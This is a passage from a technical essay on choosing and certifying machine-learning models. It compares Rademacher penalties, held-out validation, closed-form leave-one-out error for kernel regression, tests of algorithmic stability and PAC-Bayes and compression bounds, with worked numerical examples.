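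Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1997), in *An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods*, had also found that a penalty large enough to guarantee a bound can be too large for choosing a model well. Vapnik's original penalty includes a logarithmic factor to cover the worst case, and they dropped the factor because it made the method uncompetitive. With 2,000 examples, 100 label switches and a training error of 20%, the penalty is 55 percentage points with the factor and 16 without it.

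They also proved a limit on methods that use only the training errors and the complexity of each class. For every such method, there are two kinds of problem where the method does badly on at least one and held-out data does well on both. If two problems produce the same training errors, such a method must make the same choice in both, even if the right choices differ. Adjusting the penalty by a constant factor does not help. The Rademacher penalty also uses the training inputs, so this theorem does not cover it directly, but the two-frequency example shows that the penalty can also lead to the wrong choice.

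Some evidence comes from real data with few examples. In *Rademacher Complexity and Structural Risk Minimization*, Oneto, Anguita and colleagues (2012) used Rademacher complexity and maximum discrepancy to choose support vector machines for classifying human gene-expression data. The chosen classifiers beat those that other methods selected, including methods that hold out data.

### Held-out data

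Held-out examples play no part in training, so Hoeffding's inequality applies directly to the model's error on them. With 10,000 held-out examples, the true error exceeds the measured error by more than 1.2 percentage points at most 5% of the time. This holds for any model, however large. The Rademacher bound's confidence term alone is larger than this margin, even with 50,000 training examples.

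A guarantee that covers 1,000 models tested on the same held-out set, instead of one, has a margin of 2.2 points rather than 1.2. The increase is small because the margin grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of models. This assumes the developer fixes the list of models in advance. A developer who keeps revising a model in response to its held-out errors is searching a much larger set of possible models.

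Held-out data can give a more precise estimate of the difference between two models' errors than of either error alone, because the difference depends only on the examples where the models disagree. If they disagree on 2% of inputs, the difference measured on 10,000 examples is typically within 0.14 percentage points of the true one.

Holding out data leaves less for training. In Nagarajan and Kolter's MNIST experiment, test error fell in proportion to 1/n^0.43. If that trend holds, holding out 10,000 of 50,000 examples raises the error by about a tenth, for example from 2.0% to 2.2%. The developer can retrain the chosen model on all 50,000, but the held-out guarantee does not cover the retrained model.

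Kearns and colleagues show that the error from holding out data exceeds that of any other selection method by at most the sum of two terms. One shrinks as the held-out share grows. The other is large only if the error drops sharply when the model trains on the full data instead of the reduced set. This can happen in the modulo-11 example. If each input lists 45,000 integers, a learner can solve for the weights with 50,000 examples, but with 40,000 it will almost certainly pick the wrong weights and have an error of 10/11.

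A held-out error also provides no explanation, as Gastpar and colleagues objected. An error of 5% does not show whether more data, a wider network or another optimizer would help. Held-out error can be measured only after training, so comparing 100 designs takes 100 training runs.

### Leave-one-out error from a single fit

Leave-one-out error normally takes n training runs, but for kernel regression, which includes ridge regression, one is enough. The method minimizes the total squared error plus λ times the squared norm of the function. Its predictions on the training inputs are Ay, where y is the list of labels and A = K(K + λI)⁻¹. K is the table of similarities between training inputs, and I is the identity matrix. The diagonal entry Aᵢᵢ is the leverage of example i, which is how much the prediction on it moves when its own label rises by 1. The formula is

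leave-one-out residual = (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) / (1 − Aᵢᵢ)

To derive it, let g be the function trained without example i. Put the example back, but with g's own prediction g(xᵢ) as its label. The function g fits this label perfectly, so it is still the best solution. The data now differ from the original data only in label i, which has changed by g(xᵢ) − yᵢ. The prediction on example i has therefore changed by Aᵢᵢ times that amount:

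g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ) + Aᵢᵢ(g(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

Solving for yᵢ − g(xᵢ) gives the formula.

For example, with f(x) = wx, λ = 1 and three training points, the best w is Σxy / (Σx² + 1) = 15/15 = 1.

| x | Label | Prediction | Residual | Leverage | Leave-one-out residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.07 | 2.14 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0.27 | −2.73 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.60 | 2.50 |

Retraining without the third point confirms the last row. It gives w = 3/6 = 0.5 and a prediction of 1.5, which is 2.5 below the label. The average squared error is 3.0 on the training data and 6.1 with leave-one-out.

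For an interpolating kernel machine, the residual is 0 and the leverage is 1, so the formula becomes 0/0. Bachmann, Hofmann and Lucchi (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Leave-One-Out Error*, work out the limit as λ goes to zero. If K is invertible, the leave-one-out residual is the i-th entry of K⁻¹y divided by the i-th diagonal entry of K⁻¹. For two inputs with similarity 0.5 to each other and 1 to themselves, and labels of +1 and −1, the residuals are 1.5 and −1.5. Retraining gives the same result, because a machine trained on only one of the points predicts half that point's label on the other.

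### How well leave-one-out error tracks test error

Bachmann and colleagues applied these formulas to very wide neural networks. A network of unlimited width, trained with small steps, behaves like a kernel machine with a fixed kernel, the neural tangent kernel. For the kernel of a five-layer network on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the leave-one-out error was close to the test error with as few as 500 training examples, and very close with 20,000.

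Bachmann and colleagues also randomized a growing share of the 20,000 training labels. The model still fitted every label, but the leave-one-out error rose with the test error and matched it almost perfectly. Belkin had this kind of exception in mind when arguing that no ordinary penalty could follow label noise. To compare the result with a clean test set, however, they had to score each left-out prediction against the original label. A developer who has only the noisy labels can estimate only the error on equally noisy new data.

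Another test involved double descent, in which test error peaks when a model becomes just large enough to interpolate and then falls as the model grows further. Bachmann and colleagues trained the top layer of random networks of different widths on 5,000 MNIST digits. The test error and the leave-one-out error both peaked at a width of about 5,000. At that width, some leverages are almost 1, so the leave-one-out formula divides by numbers close to zero. They proved that the peak in the leave-one-out loss grows with n, assuming the eigenvectors of K point in random directions. The empirical Rademacher complexity can't reproduce this curve because it stays at 1 once the network can fit every labeling.

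In the most practical experiment, Bachmann and colleagues took standard image networks trained on ImageNet and retrained only the last layer on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They did the same with networks with random weights. The table shows the accuracies.

| Network | Pretrained: test | Pretrained: leave-one-out | Random: test | Random: leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | 72.5% | 71.3% | 51.7% | 49.9% |
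| ResNet-18 | 67.2% | 67.5% | 37.7% | 37.1% |
| AlexNet | 57.6% | 58.2% | 24.2% | 23.7% |
| VGG-16 | 56.6% | 56.8% | 29.3% | 29.2% |

Leave-one-out accuracy was within 1.8 points of test accuracy in every case and ranked the networks correctly in both groups. The fixed layers were not trained on the CIFAR-10 training images. If they had been, each left-out image would already have influenced the features, and the leave-one-out error could have been too low.

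### Guarantees for leave-one-out error

Close agreement in experiments is not a guarantee. Bachmann and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Patil and colleagues that the leave-one-out error of ridge regression converges to the true error as data accumulates, under mild assumptions about the distribution. Hypothesis stability gives nearest-neighbor rules an even more general guarantee. Kearns and Ron showed that guarantees for other algorithms must also rely on some form of stability.

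For interpolating rules, leave-one-out error also leads to a bound. In *Understanding Generalization via Leave-One-Out Conditional Mutual Information*, Haghifam, Moran and colleagues (2022) consider drawing n + 1 examples, leaving one out at random and training on the rest. An interpolating model can be wrong only on the example it did not see, so any error it makes identifies that example. They measure how much information the model's errors carry about which example was left out. Dividing this by its maximum, ln(n + 1), gives an upper bound on the average true error.

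They also give an upper limit on the information that depends on the leave-one-out error. With 50,000 examples, their results imply that the bound is at most 6.8% when the average true error is 5%. For the memorize-all rule in the two-frequency example, whose true error is 34.2%, the bound is at most 40.1%, which is informative, unlike the Rademacher bound for the same rule. But the result is mainly theoretical, because the information is an average over training sets, and estimating it for even one set of examples takes one training run per left-out example.

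### What is feasible for trained networks

Exact leave-one-out error on ImageNet would take about 1.28 million training runs. Ten-fold cross-validation takes ten runs and measures the error of networks trained on 90% of the data. Feldman and Zhang needed thousands of networks to score individual examples, but estimating one network's overall error on a single held-out set takes far less compute. The closed form for leave-one-out error also takes little compute when only the last layer is trained, as in the transfer experiment.

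Other work uses the leave-one-out idea during training instead of afterwards. Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, treat each example in a minibatch, the small group of examples used for one step, as a test case for the others. A step is useful for new data if the examples' gradients agree. For one weight, let μ be the mean gradient over a minibatch of b examples and σ² its variance. The average product of two different examples' gradients is then

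μ² − σ²/(b − 1)

Litman and Guo's method updates the weight only if this is positive. With 101 examples, the mean gradient has to be more than a tenth of the standard deviation. The method is a small change to Adam and stores one extra number per weight. They report that it reduces memorization in some tasks and improves the fine-tuning of language models on noisy preference data.

This helps produce a better model but doesn't certify it. The argument that the estimate is unbiased assumes a fresh minibatch, but most image training reuses each example many times.

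### Why stability is hard to test

Guarantees for leave-one-out error depend on stability. Theorists can prove that nearest neighbors and ridge regression are stable by analyzing the methods, but modern training procedures are usually too complex for that. A developer might instead test an algorithm for stability by retraining it on altered data. *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability* (Kim and Barber, 2021) studies tests in which the tester can run the algorithm on real or simulated data and examine the resulting models, but doesn't know how the algorithm works. *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (Luo and Barber, 2024) proves a limit on how often any universally valid test can confirm that an algorithm is stable, given the test's data and computing time.

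As a simplified example of the difficulty, suppose an algorithm counts as stable if removing one of 1,000 training examples noticeably changes a prediction at most 5% of the time. A test of stability is valid if it approves an unstable algorithm at most 5% of the time, whatever the algorithm and the data distribution.

An algorithm might behave well unless its training set contains one particular rare input, in which case its predictions depend on whether the number of training examples is odd or even. This algorithm is stable if the input never occurs in the data, but unstable if the input makes up slightly more than 0.005% of the data, because it then appears in just over 5% of training sets.

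A tester with 1,000 examples has about a 95% chance of not seeing the rare input, and then can't tell the two cases apart. Simulated data doesn't help if there are infinitely many possible inputs, because the tester can't guess which one to try. A test that approves the unstable case at most 5% of the time can therefore approve the stable case at most about 5.3% of the time, which is hardly better than ignoring the data and approving 5% of algorithms at random. With 50,000 examples, 50 times the size of the training set, the test could approve the stable case up to about 65% of the time.

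The limit applies to tests that have to work for every algorithm. A developer can avoid it by using a method that is stable by design, such as subbagging, which averages models trained on random subsets. For subsets of half the data, Soloff and colleagues prove that the share of single-example removals that shift a prediction by more than ε is at most roughly 1/(nε²), ignoring constants. With 50,000 examples, at most about 5% of removals shift a prediction by more than 2% of its range. Subbagging requires training many models.

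### PAC-Bayes and compression bounds

The tightest bounds for large networks come from PAC-Bayes theory. The developer picks a probability distribution P over models before seeing the data, called the prior. Training then produces another distribution Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average true error of models drawn from Q is at most their average training error plus

√((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n)

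The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how much Q differs from P. The penalty is small if the prior P gives high probability to models like the trained ones.

Compression bounds apply the same idea to a single model. If a code fixed in advance describes the model in b bits, the ln N in the bound for a finite class becomes b·ln 2. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the description can be at most about 1,440 bits if the penalty is to stay below 10 percentage points. For the small Inception network in the random-label experiments, that is less than one bit per thousand weights. With the 1.28 million images of ImageNet, the limit is about 37,000 bits, or 4.6 kilobytes.

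PAC-Bayes bounds can be tight on easy tasks, as Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues showed on MNIST. One reason is that researchers often train the prior on part of the data and compute the bound on the rest. This resembles a held-out test, except that the final model can also learn from the examples used to compute the bound.

Language models have far more weights as well as far more data. With a billion independent examples, a penalty of 10 percentage points allows a compressed model of about 29 million bits, or 0.03 bits per weight for a model with a billion weights. Words in the same document are not independent, so the effective number of examples is smaller. In 2023, Lotfi and colleagues published non-vacuous bounds for small language models that they had pretrained in a restricted way to make them easy to compress.

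A tight bound is not necessarily useful for choosing a model. Zhang and Louis computed a common PAC-Bayes measure for ResNet-50 with fixed training settings and got nearly the same values on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although the test errors clearly differed. Corrupting the labels hardly changed similar measures. The first problem may not matter to a developer choosing between networks for one dataset, but the second would matter when choosing between a cleaned and an uncleaned training set. Zhang and Louis also found that a compression bound by Lotfi and colleagues, which they call the tightest available, was fragile in both its training-error term and its complexity term.

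Another PAC-Bayes bound, by Valle-Pérez and Louis, uses the probability that a network with random weights fits the training data. It did better in Zhang and Louis's tests, where it was close to the true error, ranked the three datasets correctly and rose steadily with label noise. The bound doesn't depend on the optimizer or the learning rate, so it can't help choose them. It also doesn't account for feature learning, the way training changes a network's internal features. It could still help a developer compare architectures before training them.

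### Whether to ask bounds for guidance

Supporters of validation argue that it measures the quantity the developer cares about, works for any model and requires only setting aside some data. *Model Selection for Treatment Choice* (2016), which concerns rules for deciding who should receive a treatment, describes the Rademacher penalty as elegant but "computationally burdensome" and finds a held-out penalty much easier to use. Koltchinskii, who introduced Rademacher penalties, reports in the *Rejoinder* (2007) to a discussion of local Rademacher complexities that Blanchard and Massart stressed serious difficulties with penalties in practice, and replies that one can hardly disagree.

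Koltchinskii defends complexity bounds by arguing that cross-validation is practical but does not explicitly account for the intrinsic complexity of the problem. A theorist can adapt local Rademacher complexities to the structure of a particular problem. This is an argument for using the bounds to understand a problem, and it is strongest before training, when there is no model to validate.

Anguita, Ghio and colleagues (2011) say that holding out data can be unreliable when the sample is very small, and that Rademacher bounds are reliable, though not tight. With 60 examples, holding out 12 gives a Hoeffding margin of 35 points. The Rademacher bound gives no better guarantee, since its confidence term alone is 53 points. But that term is the same for every model, so the bound can still rank them using all 60 examples. Leave-one-out error also uses all the examples, and training 60 times is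 usually feasible with so little data.

Cross-validation can be difficult when examples are independent but come from different distributions, such as measurements from different hospitals, because a held-out example may not represent the others. In the *Rejoinder*, Koltchinskii lists this difficulty among Blanchard and Massart's reasons for studying penalties. The ghost-sample proof of the Rademacher bound still works, because it only exchanges each example with a copy from the same distribution. The resulting bound covers the average error over the distributions in the training set.

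It doesn't cover a new hospital, and neither does a held-out set from the old hospitals. The developer needs labeled examples from the new hospital, and with 200 of them, Hoeffding's margin is 8.7 points.
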